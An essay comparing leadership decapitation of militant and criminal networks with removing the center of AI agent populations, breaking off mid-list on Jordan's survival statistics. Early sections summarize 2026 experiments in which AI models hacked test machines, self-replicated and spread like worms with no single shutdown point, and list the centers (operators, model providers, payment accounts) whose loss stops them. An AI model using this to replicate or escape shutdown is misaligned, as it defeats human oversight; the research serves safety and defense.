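# Removing leaders from militant groups and removing the center from AI agent populations

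## Leaders, cells and AI agents without a center

Governments that fight terrorist and insurgent groups often try to kill or arrest the groups' leaders. Researchers call this decapitation and have long disagreed about whether it works. Some militants have tried to do without leaders so that the police would have nobody to remove. The same question now comes up about AI agents, which are running copies of an AI model that pursue a task over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. By 2026, large numbers of them were often working at the same time. Is a population of agents safer from suppression if it has no leader to remove, and what does it give up in exchange?

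Decapitation in the strict sense is the killing or capture of a group's top leader or leaders. For AI agents, the counterpart is removing a coordinating agent. Much then depends on succession, the replacement of a lost leader by another who can do the same work. In *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, a May 2012 Belfer Center policy brief, US Army strategist Bryan Price argued that succession is unusually hard in terrorist groups. Their leaders have to inspire people to commit violence, which a mere manager cannot do. Secrecy discourages them from setting up routines that a successor could take over. The rewards for a successor are also less obvious than in a drug cartel, where money keeps attracting candidates despite the great danger.

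It isn't clear that any of this holds for software. An AI model's weights are the numbers that make it up after training, and copies with the same weights have the same dispositions. Anyone with the weights and a computer to run them on can replace a lost agent with a copy that has the same skills, though perhaps not the same memory. An operator is the person or company that launches agents and controls the computers they run on. A headless population is a large number of agents active at once with no agent, server or operator directing them all.

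### Three ways to look leaderless

People use "leaderless" for at least three arrangements, and a leader's removal does something different in each.

One is a hierarchy that hides its upper levels. Orders pass down and reports pass up, as in any hierarchy, but many underground movements divide the bottom level into cells, small units whose members know each other and little about the rest of the movement. From outside, the cells can look like scattered bands acting on their own, and police who capture a whole cell may learn almost nothing about the others. But the cells still take orders from a command, and someone who finds it can cut them all off from direction at once.

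A network can also have hubs but no command. A hub is a member with far more links than most others, whether or not that member gives orders. A fundraiser could be a hub, as could a forger whom everyone uses. Nobody takes instructions from the forger, but the forger's arrest would hurt the whole network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system with this structure, a program that copied itself from machine to machine inside a test network. Copies on powerful machines ran a language model, and copies on machines too weak to run one sent their questions to the powerful machines. The powerful machines gave no orders to the others, but a copy on a weak machine that lost its link to them would have had no way to reason about its next step.

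*Leaderless resistance today* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes small groups and individuals who fight for a shared cause without central coordination or explicit communication between cells. The American anti-government activist Louis Beam popularized this doctrine, called leaderless resistance, in an essay. An informer can betray only the people in the informer's own cell. Garfinkel also argues that the strategy defeats investigators who map networks. The cells have no contacts with each other to map. But this also means that a cell cannot ask another for help or pass on what it learned from a failure.

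An agency that mistakes a hidden hierarchy for unconnected cells will miss a commander it could have caught, and one that makes the opposite mistake will spend years looking for a commander who doesn't exist.

### What could be the center of an agent population

"Leader" is too narrow a word for what an agent population might lose. A center, more broadly, is any person, agent, machine or service on which the rest of a network depends for direction, contact or resources. For AI agents there are several candidates:

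- A coordinator, meaning an agent that assigns work to other agents. This is the closest thing to a human leader, and probably the easiest to replace.
- A shared channel, a place where agents leave messages and files for each other, like the message boards that OpenAI's agents used in 2026. It gives no orders, but agents that meet only there lose touch when someone closes it.
- The operator's computers. If every agent runs on them, the operator can stop the whole population at once, whatever the agents' relations with each other.
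- The company that serves the model. Many agents consist of a few text files and a program that sends each question to a model running elsewhere. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that such an agent only has to copy the text files to copy itself. It never touches the weights. The price is a heavier reliance on outside resources, and a company that refuses its requests leaves it with nothing to think with.
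- A payment account. Agents that rent computers need money, and a bank or cloud provider can freeze it.

A population without a leader can therefore still have a center. A thousand agents may take orders from nobody and still all stop within a second of each other because they were using one company's model. The most capable models are the most exposed to this kind of shutdown. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the largest models have to run in data centers, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. By contrast, developers of small open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download a copy, and no company controls where it runs.

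### Why malware invites the comparison

The comparison with militant groups comes partly from computer security. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that wait for commands, and investigators have often stopped one by seizing the server that sent them, a nearly pure form of decapitation. The machines stayed infected but received no more orders. Malware without a commander is also old. A worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, needs no orders to spread. But a traditional worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods, and Guan and colleagues note that repairing those particular flaws has so far been enough to interrupt it. An AI agent that ran on the machines it took over might need no command server and could also change its approach when one failed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) infers that a widely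 spread worm of this kind may keep going after its original attacker is gone. It adds that defenders can still block the worm's spread if they isolate machines, revoke stolen credentials, divide networks into separate zones and repair flaws. These methods are slower than seizing a command server, but they still work when there is no center.

### How far self-copying AI had come by late 2026

A headless population can exist outside any company's control only if its agents can set up working copies of themselves on new machines. Three teams published tests of this in 2026, all on networks they had prepared for the purpose.

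The first came from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models break into deliberately weak machines and install a working AI there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working model in 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. These two had no access to their own weights and installed those of another Qwen model instead, so a population started this way by Claude would not have consisted of copies of Claude.

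The copies could make further copies. In one run, a chain that began with a single instruction crossed from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. But such chains were fragile. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If every attempt had a 6% chance, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. That rate is poor when defenders are hunting the copies, but a program can easily try again. Air and colleagues conclude that defenders could not contain such an agent at a single point, because they would have to disable every copy.

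In June, Guan and colleagues reported that they had released their worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines, leaving it alone for seven days each time. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, about 62% of the network, and in some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. It ran on an open-weight model, so no company could refuse it service, and the researchers write that there was "no single point of control whose removal halts propagation". They had planted common real-world weaknesses in the network and chose not to give the worm any means of hiding.

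Anthropic's test followed in October and drew the most attention. Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices, and that defenders would struggle to stop such a program because there would be no single place to turn it off. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion or fewer parameters (the individual numbers among the weights) could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. If small models kept improving at their past rate, the researchers expected them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

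This result is weaker evidence for a population without a center than the warning suggests. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. That server was the network's center, and switching it off would presumably have ended the spread. The target machines also required no login. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed. Zhou and Freeman had themselves called the result an upper bound on real-world success. The main evidence that copies can do without any central machine comes from the tests from May and June.

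Nolan reports an October finding that when small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. Unconnected human cells have great trouble passing on experience, but these copies did it without a coordinator, by inheriting a file.

Other researchers doubt that copies could spread unnoticed. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared Palisade's test machines to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would make a lot of noise. O'Reilly knew of nobody who had done this outside a laboratory with a locally run language model. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,'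 study finds* made the same point about traffic and worried more about people misusing agents. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) also argues that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. These objections concern detection, and even a network that is easy to detect can take a long time to clear machine by machine.

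Two more cautious assessments rely on older evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates autonomous replication as speculative, based on two studies from 2025 that disagree. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses results from the third quarter of 2025, found several of the necessary skills improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments. The 2026 tests supersede both on whether a model can complete the whole sequence. They do not settle whether copies could pay for computers, avoid detection and keep this up for months against people trying to stop them. They also provide little evidence about whether agents would spread unprompted, because the researchers in all three tests had set the models to do it.

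AI agents running on household devices would also be very slow. Anthropic's researchers split a model of 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and it produced roughly one word every three seconds. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site, reports their estimate for a network the size of Kimwolf, a botnet that held more than two million devices at its peak. Such a network could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once, with a combined output equal to that of some 40 high-end AI chips. The population would be extremely hard to switch off, but it would have only as much computing power as a modest cluster that a company can rent.

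### What "weakened" can mean

Whether removing a center works depends on what counts as success. The group may end, or it may survive but attack less. It may attack as often as before but with less organization, so that its members choose easier targets or act without a plan. Or it may keep attacking competently for decades without ever achieving its goals.

These outcomes can move in opposite directions after the same event. In the Belfer Center brief, Price measured whether groups ended. He granted that decapitation may do harm in the short term, and compared it to chemotherapy. A researcher who counts attacks in the year after a leader's death could correctly reach the opposite verdict from one who checks whether the group still exists ten years later. Price also mentions drug cartels, where killing or capturing the bosses has often led to more cartels and more violence. A government could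 therefore destroy one cartel after another while violence increased.

The strictest of these standards is harder to meet for AI agents, because a population has ended only when no copy is running and nobody, human or agent, will start another from the stored weights. Making attacks fewer or clumsier is easier, since agents that lose their coordinator or shared channel may repeat each other's work or stop combining their results. A militant group can survive and still fail in its strategic aims, if it wanted a state or a revolution and didn't get one. But a worm that exists only to spread has no other aim, so it has not failed while copies of it are still spreading.

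## What organization theory and network models predict

Removing a leader should hurt a group only if the leader mattered and a successor is hard to find. Price bases his case for decapitation on these two conditions in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, a journal article from the same year as his policy brief. A group can manage without an aging founder who no longer decides anything, even if the founder is impossible to replace. A brilliant commander with three able deputies matters a great deal but is still a poor target, because a deputy could take over.

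Price expects leaders to matter more in terrorist groups than in companies. Researchers often found that chief executives affected company performance less than expected, Price notes, partly because boards, regulators and markets limit what an executive can do. A terrorist leader usually answers to nobody, unless a state sponsors the group, and can change its structure, its identity and the pace of its attacks.

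### Why a successor may be hard to find

Price argues that terrorist groups are especially exposed because they are violent, secret and committed to values rather than profit.

Members of violent groups risk death together, which makes them unusually close, and a change of leader is more likely to unsettle a very close group. An illegal group also has no legal authority behind its orders, so its leader has to rely on charisma, which a deputy does not inherit with the job.

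The policy brief pointed out that secrecy discourages leaders from writing down how their group works. The article adds that leaders also have a more selfish reason, since a deputy who knows how to run the group could take it over. Abu Nidal, who led a Palestinian militant group, was so afraid of a plot that he ordered the killing of 170 followers in a single night. Abimael Guzmán of Peru's Shining Path prepared nobody to command in his absence. Whoever succeeds such a leader has no written instructions and may not know who all the members are.

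To explain the role of values, Price borrows a distinction from the leadership scholar James MacGregor Burns. Transactional leaders give followers something in exchange for their work, such as a wage. Transformational leaders change what followers believe and what they will sacrifice. A drug cartel can run on transactions, but Price thinks that a terrorist group needs a transformational leader to keep its members and recruit more. After the arrest of Andreas Baader, who led West Germany's Red Army Faction, the next generation may have had better managers, but none of them gained the same influence over the group. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo needed its leader to explain its doctrine, which mixed Buddhism, Christian prophecy and New Age medicine. The sect lost more than 90% of its members in the 1990s, after his arrest.

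The Aum case is weaker evidence than it looks, because police arrested the leader after the sect had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and many members would probably have left after the attack no matter who was in charge. A larger problem is that nearly every terrorist group is violent, secret and driven by values. The theory can therefore explain why decapitation might work better on terrorists than on drug cartels, but it explains much less about why one terrorist group collapses after losing its leader and another survives.

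### What lets a group outlast its leaders

The political scientist Jenna Jordan argues in her book *Leadership Decapitation* that bureaucracy, popular support and ideology help a militant group survive the loss of its leader. This summary of her account comes from Tankel's *No Silver Bullets*, which introduces a discussion of the book by three other specialists.

A bureaucracy has a clear chain of command, so everyone knows who takes over and the successor already knows the work. Popular support keeps recruits and other help coming, and a group can earn it by providing services the local community needs. Ideology protects a group that doesn't need its leader to explain its beliefs. For example, a separatist movement has little need for a leader to argue for independence in a region where most people already want it.

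Jordan's list fits Price's conditions fairly well. Bureaucracy makes succession easy, while popular support and a widely shared ideology make any particular leader matter less. The two scholars draw opposite conclusions about policy, but they could agree that a small sect around a charismatic founder is fragile and that a large movement with offices and deputies is not. They disagree about how many groups resemble the sect. Price thinks secrecy keeps routines rare. Craig Whiteside, one of the specialists in Tankel's collection, gives a counterexample. After American forces killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in 2006, the organization that later became the Islamic State standardized its succession and attached authority to the office instead of the person. If Whiteside is right, a manhunt can push a vulnerable group to build the routines it needs to survive the loss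 of a leader.

Megan Stewart, another of the specialists, doubts that Jordan has explained the survival of terrorist groups. Large size, bureaucracy and public services are typical of insurgencies, which hold territory or try to, whereas a small underground group can hardly run clinics. So the theory may show that insurgencies survive decapitation better than terrorist groups do, which Price could accept without changing much. Stewart also points out that governments choose their targets. They aimed most of the strikes in Jordan's data at nine organizations, which therefore had good reason to learn how to replace a leader. Their resilience might come from that practice rather than from their ideology.

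Colin Clarke, the third specialist, questions targeting leaders because he thinks a group is more likely to survive losing even a very charismatic leader than losing its supply network. If he is right, the most important center of a militant group may be a financier or a smuggling route.

### Whether scattered remnants are more dangerous

In *Does Decapitation Work?*, an article on campaigns against insurgents, Johnston sees little evidence that destroying a group's command breaks it into local cells that are harder to find than the original organization, as many critics of decapitation fear. He writes that researchers have not shown that losing a leader flattens a group, or that flat groups stand up better to a state. Even if a group does break up into cells that barely know each other, he argues, it may be weaker, because moving people and messages between cells becomes difficult and dangerous.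 The group then struggles to organize the many people that a sustained campaign of sophisticated attacks requires.

Johnston's example of a dependent group is the Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna, a communist movement that rose against the government of Sri Lanka in 1971 and again in 1987. In each conflict the authorities captured its leader, Rohana Wijeweera, who had planned its strategy and operations. His commanders failed to carry out the plans he left, and the government soon defeated the movement. The commanders still had the plans, so they presumably lacked the skill or authority to make others act on them.

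The two sides of this dispute partly use different standards of success, since cells can be very hard to eliminate but incapable of anything larger than a shooting. How the cells formed probably matters too. A movement that planned from the start to operate in cells can give each one its own money, weapons and training. People in the fragments of a broken hierarchy used to get all of these from above, along with their orders. I expect such fragments to do worse, though neither Price nor Johnston tests this.

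Clarke adds that splinter groups may compete, as criminal organizations in Mexico did for the territory and trade that fallen drug bosses left behind. Johnston's reply does not remove this risk, because a splinter group can be more brutal than its parent without mounting large operations.

Even intact networks have weaknesses if they lack a central command. In 2008, Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Calvert Jones argued that al-Qaeda might be less threatening than many people thought. Ballinger (2022) summarizes their reasoning in *Insurgency as Complex Network*: decentralized networks are flexible and adapt well, but they have trouble holding together and making decisions, which can lead them to take excessive risks. If nobody can forbid an attack, the most reckless cell decides how much risk the whole movement runs, because the police response to its attack affects everyone.

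A network without a command also finds it hard to make peace, so a government that kills everyone able to sign for the enemy may regret it. Ballinger contrasts the FARC, a strictly hierarchical guerrilla army in Colombia, with the Taliban, a loose alliance of factions. The FARC's leaders could bring their members into the peace accord they signed in 2016. Earlier deals in Afghanistan failed in good part because so many factions had to agree.

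### What control costs in secrecy

Even if command brings such advantages, a secret group has difficulty keeping much of it because it has to balance the three needs in the title of Jacob Shapiro's 2007 Stanford doctoral thesis, *The Terrorist's Challenge: Security, Efficiency, and Control*. Price cites Shapiro for the point that lower-ranking members are less committed to a group's objectives than its leaders.

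A leader who hands out money and weapons has to monitor how members use them, because one member may keep some of the money and another may attack a target that drives away the group's supporters. Monitoring requires accounts, reports and meetings, and the police can seize an account book or follow someone to a meeting. A leader who asks for fewer reports is safer from the police but knows less about what the members are doing. Price cites al-Qaeda's records, found at Sinjar in Iraq in 2007, as an example of paperwork that can help a state destroy an organization.

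This tradeoff also connects Price's argument with Jordan's. The routines that make it easy for a new leader to take over a group also make it easy for anyone who captures its files to learn how it works. A group that holds territory can keep these routines because it can guard an office, which an underground cell in a hostile city mostly cannot do. A movement without a center has no reports for the police to intercept, but it also has nobody who can stop a cell from bombing the wrong building.

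### Random loss and targeted loss

Network models represent the links between members and leave out charisma and belief. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 members and 20,000 links, or an average of four links per member. They placed the links in one network at random, so most members had roughly four. In the other, each new member was more likely to link to members who already had many links, which produced a few hubs and many members with only two or three links. The researchers then removed members, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured how many steps it took to get from one remaining member to another.

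Randomly removing 5% of the members of the network with hubs left its average path as short as before. Removing the best-connected 5% instead doubled the average path, and removing about 18% in this way broke the network into small pieces. A map of the real Internet with 6,209 nodes behaved the same way but was even more fragile. Removing its best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path, and the network broke up at about 3%. A network with hubs therefore withstands random losses very well but is highly vulnerable to an attacker who knows where the hubs are.

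Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, worked out how many members a network can lose at random before it disintegrates. The threshold is

f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

where f is the fraction lost and κ (kappa) is the mean of the squared number of links, divided by the mean number of links.

The squares appear in the formula because following a link is ten times as likely to lead to a member with ten links as to a member with one. The average number of links among members reached this way is κ. One of those is the link just followed, which leaves κ − 1 leading onward. If a fraction f of all members has disappeared at random, only (κ − 1)(1 − f) of the onward links still lead to anyone. As long as this number is above one, the paths keep branching and a large part of the network stays connected. Below one, every path soon ends. Setting the number equal to one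 gives the formula.

In a large random network with an average of four links per member, the mean square is 4² + 4 = 20. So κ is 20/4 = 5, and the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The police would have to arrest three quarters of the members at random before the network fell apart. If every member had exactly four links, the mean square would be only 16, κ would be 4 and the threshold would be about 67%. Unequal numbers of links make a network more resistant to random loss, especially if it has hubs. Cohen and colleagues put the threshold for the Internet above 99%.

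*Network resilience* (2020), a review, estimates the threshold for random networks as one minus the reciprocal of the mean number of links, which again comes to 75%. Albert and colleagues reported a conflicting figure of about 28% for such a network and wrote that it hardly mattered whether the losses were random or targeted. The reference list of *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* records that the journal printed a correction to their article in 2001, and 75% is the figure to use for random loss. The same branching argument gives roughly 36% for targeted loss, reached by removing everyone who started with six or more links and nearly everyone with five, so it matters a good deal whom the police arrest even in a network with no real hubs.

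A network can be badly damaged well before it reaches the threshold. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* makes this point about targeted attacks, extending the formula to the removal of the best-connected members. If a group's messages take eight steps instead of four, the group is still connected, but the police have twice as many couriers to catch.

The formula also depends on assumptions that militant groups rarely meet. It assumes that links are random, that membership is very large, and that there are no loops, which are chains of links that lead back to where they started. Three friends who all know each other form a loop, and underground cells consist mostly of such loops. Martonosi, Altner and colleagues (2011), in *A New Framework for Network Disruption*, say that random networks bear little resemblance to real ones but make a useful benchmark. I would use the 75%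 figure as a benchmark too.

### Twelve members in three arrangements

A group of 12 people has 66 possible pairs. In a star network, one person, the hub, knows the other 11, and they know only the hub. Every pair can communicate, but 55 of the 66 must go through the hub, so arresting the hub leaves the other 11 people unable to reach each other.

If the same people instead form four separate cells of three, in which each member knows the other two, only 12 pairs can reach each other, three in each cell. Removing any one member leaves 10 pairs. The loss is small because few pairs could reach each other in the first place.

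A third arrangement is closer to how many underground hierarchies work. One member of each cell serves as its contact and knows the contacts of all the other cells. All 66 pairs can then communicate. If the police arrest one contact, the other two members of that cell are cut off from the other cells, and 37 pairs can still communicate.

Suppose that a captured member betrays everyone he or she knows. The table shows how many others a single capture exposes.

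| | Star | Four separate cells | Four cells with contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 11 | 12 | 18 |
| Pairs that can reach each other | 66 | 12 | 66 |
| Pairs left after losing an ordinary member | 55 | 10 | 55 |
| Pairs left after losing a hub or contact | 0 | (no hub) | 37 |
| Others exposed by an ordinary member | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Others exposed by a hub or contact | 11 | (no hub) | 5 |

If the police catch members at random, the star does slightly better than separate cells. An average capture exposes about 1.8 other members, compared with two in a separate cell, and the group has full communication until the hub is caught. Cells do better only against police who can identify the hub or who follow the trail from one prisoner to the next. In the star, two prisoners who talk are enough to expose all 12 members, because an ordinary member names the hub and the hub names the rest. In separate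 cells, the trail ends after three people. If there are contacts between the cells, the trail can reach the whole group, but five prisoners have to talk, which may give the others time to escape.

The star also shows how badly a threshold for random loss can mislead. Its κ is 6, so the formula gives a threshold of 80%, even though arresting the one member at the center would destroy the group. The formula is not meant for such a small, orderly network, but a police analyst could easily make the mistake of applying it to one.

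### Where secrecy and efficiency balance

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, use game theory to find which of such arrangements best balances secrecy and efficient communication. They repeat the analysis under several assumptions about secrecy and information, and the answer must depend on those assumptions. For the 12 members, a star is attractive as long as the hub is no more likely to be caught than anyone else. But a hub who talks to 11 people is presumably easier to notice than a member who talks to one, and the larger that difference is, the more the group gains from spreading the links around.

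The framework explains most features of the Jemaah Islamiyah network behind the 2002 Bali bombing, but one case cannot show that militants in general organize this way. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009) reports that networks which balance secrecy against information also hold up well when the police capture their best-connected members. Albert and colleagues found nearly the opposite for networks with hubs. The two results are compatible because a group that fears exposure will avoid building large hubs. The Internet's fragility is therefore a poor guide to a careful conspiracy, but a better one to a movement that grew quickly through friends and family with little thought about the police.

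Callahan, Shakarian and colleagues (2012), in *Shaping Operations to Attack Robust Terror Networks*, use a score for how far a network depends on its best-connected member. The score is the sum of the differences between that member's number of links and each other member's, divided by the largest sum possible for a network of that size. A star scores 1. The 12 members score 0 in separate cells and about 0.22 in cells with contacts. Callahan and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a group can easily produce a new leader, and they cite al-Qaeda in Iraq, which replaced Zarqawi in about a week.

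They suggest first arresting other people, chosen so that the remaining network depends more on its leader, and then going after the leader. In five real terrorist networks, removing at most 12% of the members raised the score by between 17% and 45%. But the score measures how equal the members are, which isn't quite the same as how replaceable they are. Four isolated cells have a perfect 0, but no cell can supply a leader to one it has never heard of.

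Martonosi and colleagues also recommend removing members other than the leader, for a different reason. They look for members whose removal forces more communication through a chosen key person, who then becomes busier and easier to catch. In one of their examples, removing one other member raised the number of separate paths that depended on the key person from 66 to 150. In every artificial network they tested, at least one removal forced more communication through the key person. But removals with a large effect were rare and hard to identify by any simple rule, so police with a rough map of the network would often pick the wrong person.

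### What happens when a network can repair itself

All of the calculations so far remove people and assume the rest of the network stays the same. In reality, the survivors look for new partners. According to *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of the Brazilian Federal Police's criminal intelligence network, a fixed network is still a good enough model if the police strike again before the real one has had time to recover.

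A group that loses its leader every three months and needs a week to find a replacement is leaderless about 8% of the time. If replacement takes two months, the share rises to two thirds. This is Price's second condition expressed as a rate, and it suggests that a government gains more from slow succession than from removing an important leader. The calculation does not account for whether each new leader is better or worse than the last.

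In 2014, Paul Duijn, Victor Kashirin and Peter Sloot simulated Dutch cannabis networks in which removed members could be replaced, and found that targeted attacks might even make a network stronger. According to Public Safety Canada's *Organized Crime* (2016), the researchers reconstructed a criminal network from two sets of data, one of them arrest records, and excluded everyone who had nothing to do with growing cannabis. For the rest, they drew up a value chain, which lists the jobs needed between planting and sale and shows who passes work to whom.

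Some jobs were common, and the people who did them had many links. These people looked like attractive targets on a map of the network but were easy to replace. Coordinators and the owners of growshops, which sell growing equipment, held the chain together. The study also identified specialists as vulnerable targets. A coordinator has something in common with a leader, but a shopkeeper does not, and a specialist such as an electrician might have very few links. Price's two conditions, whether the work needs a person and whether somebody else can do it, therefore apply to anyone in a network, with or without authority.

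In a more recent Dutch model, members decide for themselves whether to take up or give up crime and which connections to add or drop. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) calibrates the model with police intelligence on Dutch criminal organizations, mostly in the drug trade. Each simulated person has a role and weighs the benefit of crime against the risk. The benefit depends on being connected to people in the other roles that a job requires, but each further connection makes a person more visible. After an intervention, people can find new partners only among their contacts and their contacts' contacts.

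Arrests worked best when they hit brokers, the people who lie on the shortest paths between others. Crime and the number of links both fell at first, but the effect did not last. In some runs, crime rose while the network became sparser, leaving less for the police to see, which van Elteren and colleagues call "criminal opacity amplification". They compare the recovery with what followed Operation Venetic, in which British, French and Dutch police made more than 800 arrests in 2020. Dutch authorities reported huge drug seizures in Rotterdam only months later, and British drug markets soon returned to record levels.

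The University of Amsterdam's announcement of the study's journal publication, *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks?* (2025), describes the result as smaller and better organized groups. This gives some support to the critics Johnston was answering, but only for businesses. A drug network needs a few complementary skills and can do well in small units, whereas an insurgency that wants to take a capital cannot. An arrest in this model is also a rather mild form of removal, since it cuts a person's links but does not change the inclination to crime.

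Other simulations also show that early damage is a poor guide to the final state. *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption* uses the links in a real street gang to simulate nine ways of disrupting it and its recovery afterwards. Removing the most central and the highest-ranking members did the most harm at first, but in the long run the gang became more compact than before. A compact gang coordinates more easily, but its members also know more about each other, so the next informer can tell the police more.

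The best choice of targets also depends on the scale of the attack. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated attacks on an anonymous drug market on the darknet, using records of 16,847 sales among 7,295 users. Removing the structurally most important users worked when done on a large scale. When the attack could reach only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals worked better, deterring more buyers. The study suggests that a police force with few resources shouldn't spend them all on the most important users, at least in a market where strangers have to trust each other.

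### What the models leave out

Nobody has a complete map of a secret network. Ballinger says researchers piece these maps together from newspapers and court records, where commanders appear far more often than foot soldiers. One widely used kind of link in these maps can mean friendship, kinship, a shared flat or a joint attack. A study of the Bali bombers covered only 17 people and linked some of them by a vague criterion, that they had been in contact many times. The Dutch records were far richer, but dropping everyone whose role the police did not know cut the data from 8,995 entries to 603.

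Incomplete maps are a particular problem for predictions about hubs. A person may look like a hub because the police watched them most closely, and the real hub may be someone the police never noticed. Ballinger tried to avoid this problem by using 19,115 photographs from obituaries published by the Kurdish militant group PKK and linking people who appeared in the same picture. The most central people tended to hold high rank. But commanders like to pose with recruits, so the photographs may be a better guide to who was admired than to who passed on orders.

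The models also treat removing a leader as removing only his links. In the 12-member star, the result would be the same whether the hub were Guzmán or a switchboard operator. The calculation leaves out the ability to make people risk their lives, which Price considers most important, and the public support on which Jordan's argument depends. A leader in hiding who speaks only to one courier has one link, so counting links would rank him among the least important members to remove.

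Finally, the models measure how well a group's members can communicate, not whether the group can achieve its purpose. If only ten of 55 possible pairs can still reach each other, the network appears to have collapsed. But three people who share a house and a supply of explosives can plan a bombing without contacting anyone else. Counting pairs is a fair measure for a group that wants to march on a capital, but it is close to useless for one that wants to bomb a station.

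## Statistics on how long groups survive after losing a leader

A group that collapses after its leader's arrest might have collapsed anyway. Researchers therefore record when each of many groups began, lost a leader and ended, and compare the groups that lost leaders with those that did not. Jordan and Price have done much of this work on terrorist groups and reached opposite conclusions.

### What a hazard rate measures

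Comparing the share of decapitated groups that ended with the share of other groups that ended is misleading, because a group can lose a leader only while it still exists. A group that lasts 30 years gives the police far more time to find its leader than one that falls apart after eight months. Durable groups are therefore overrepresented among decapitated groups, which makes decapitation look less effective than it is. Groups founded just before a study closes cause the opposite error. They have had little time either to lose a leader or to end, so they make the two events look more closely connected than they are.

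Hazard rates largely avoid both problems. A hazard rate is the share of groups still active at the start of a period, such as a year, that end during it. If 1,000 groups have a hazard rate of 4.5% a year, 45 end in the first year and about 43 of the remaining 955 end in the second. After ten years, about 631 are left. If losing a leader makes the hazard rate 3.6 times as high, or 16.2% a year, then 162 of 1,000 groups without their leaders end in the first year, and about 171 are left after ten years.

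After ten years, 37% of the first set and 83% of the second have ended, so the second share is a little more than twice the first. "3.6 times as likely to end" describes the risk in any one year. It cannot describe the share of groups that eventually end, since nearly all of them do.

With this method, a group that loses its leader in its sixth year counts as intact for five years and as decapitated from then on. A group still active when the study ends also contributes information, because the researcher knows it lasted at least that long.

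### Jordan's two-year test

Jordan's first large study, published in 2009, covered 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which a terrorist group lost a leader to death or arrest. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, she counted an incident as a success only if the group was then inactive for two years. By that test, 17% of the incidents were successes.

Critics of this test describe it in different ways. Rowlands and Kilberg (2011), in *Organizational Structure and the Effects of Targeting Terrorist Leadership*, give the same rule as the magazine and trace the two years to the US State Department's standard for listing terrorist organizations. Price describes it as a test of whether a group survived for more than two years after the loss. If a group kept attacking for six months and then vanished, removing its leader would count as a failure under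 the stricter version and a success under Price's.

Jordan also compared groups that had lost leaders with groups that had not, and reported the results in *Can al Qaida Survive Bin Ladin's Death*, an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Of the groups that lost a leader, 53% fell apart, compared with 70% of those that never did. Jordan concluded that decapitation was often worse than doing nothing. But she was comparing raw percentages, and durable groups had more chances to lose a leader.

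The two percentages may not measure the same thing. Rowlands and Kilberg report that the 298 incidents involved 96 groups. Since 17% of 298 and 53% of 96 are both about 51, the 17% and 53% figures may describe the same collapses. If they do, a decapitated group counted as collapsed only if it became inactive soon after losing a leader, while any other group counted whenever it collapsed.

Few groups end in any given two years, so a success rate of 17% is better than it sounds. At the yearly hazard of 4.5% in the example above, which is the average Rowlands and Kilberg found in their data, only about 9% would end within two years. The comparison is rough because their groups are not the same as Jordan's, but 9% is a fairer benchmark than the 70%, which covers whole lifetimes.

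Jordan found large differences between kinds of group:

- Groups less than ten years old were the most likely to collapse. Among groups under 20, those that lost a leader collapsed 7% less often than those that did not, and among groups between 20 and 30 the gap was 20%. Groups more than 40 years old always survived. (These gaps are apparently in percentage points, because Jordan also calls the difference between 53% and 70% "almost 20%".)
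- Groups with fewer than 100 members were vulnerable, and decapitation rarely worked against groups with more than 500. Between 500 and 1,000 members, groups that lost a leader collapsed 46% less often than groups that did not.
- Religious groups that lost a leader collapsed 15% less often than other religious groups. For ideological groups, which in her data include Marxists, fascists and white supremacists, the gap was only 7%.

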